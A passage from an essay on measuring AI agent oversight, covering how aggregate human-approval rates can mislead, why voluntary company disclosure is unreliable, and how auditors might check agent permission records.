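The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose hospitals grow to nine tenths of the total and start requiring human approval for only 60% of their agents' irreversible actions. The overall figure rises from 50% to 55%, even though the hospitals are much less strict than before. Researchers can avoid both errors by following the same organizations over time and reporting high-stakes fields separately.

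The hardest problem is that much of the data comes from companies that sell agents. The 7.8-fold figure, for example, comes from Anthropic's test of its own product. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies disclose information voluntarily and sporadically about how much of their research they hand over to AI, and that each company uses its own metrics. A company can stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing, and outsiders may not know whether it stopped because the figure got worse or because it lost interest.

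Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive measures to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. This would get more companies to take part, but totals could hide the company that matters most. If four companies catch 90% of planted errors and a fifth catches 20%, the average is 76%. Regulators who saw only the average might conclude that the whole industry needed modest improvement, when the fifth company needed to take authority back from its agents immediately.

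Outsiders can check some indicators. Banks know which payments customers dispute, and public code repositories record who reviewed a change before it was merged. But only the companies that run the agents have full records of what the agents are allowed to do, which errors reviewers missed, and how permissions changed after an incident. Their figures would be more credible if they committed to publishing the same measures on fixed dates, whatever the results, and let independent auditors check them against the original logs.
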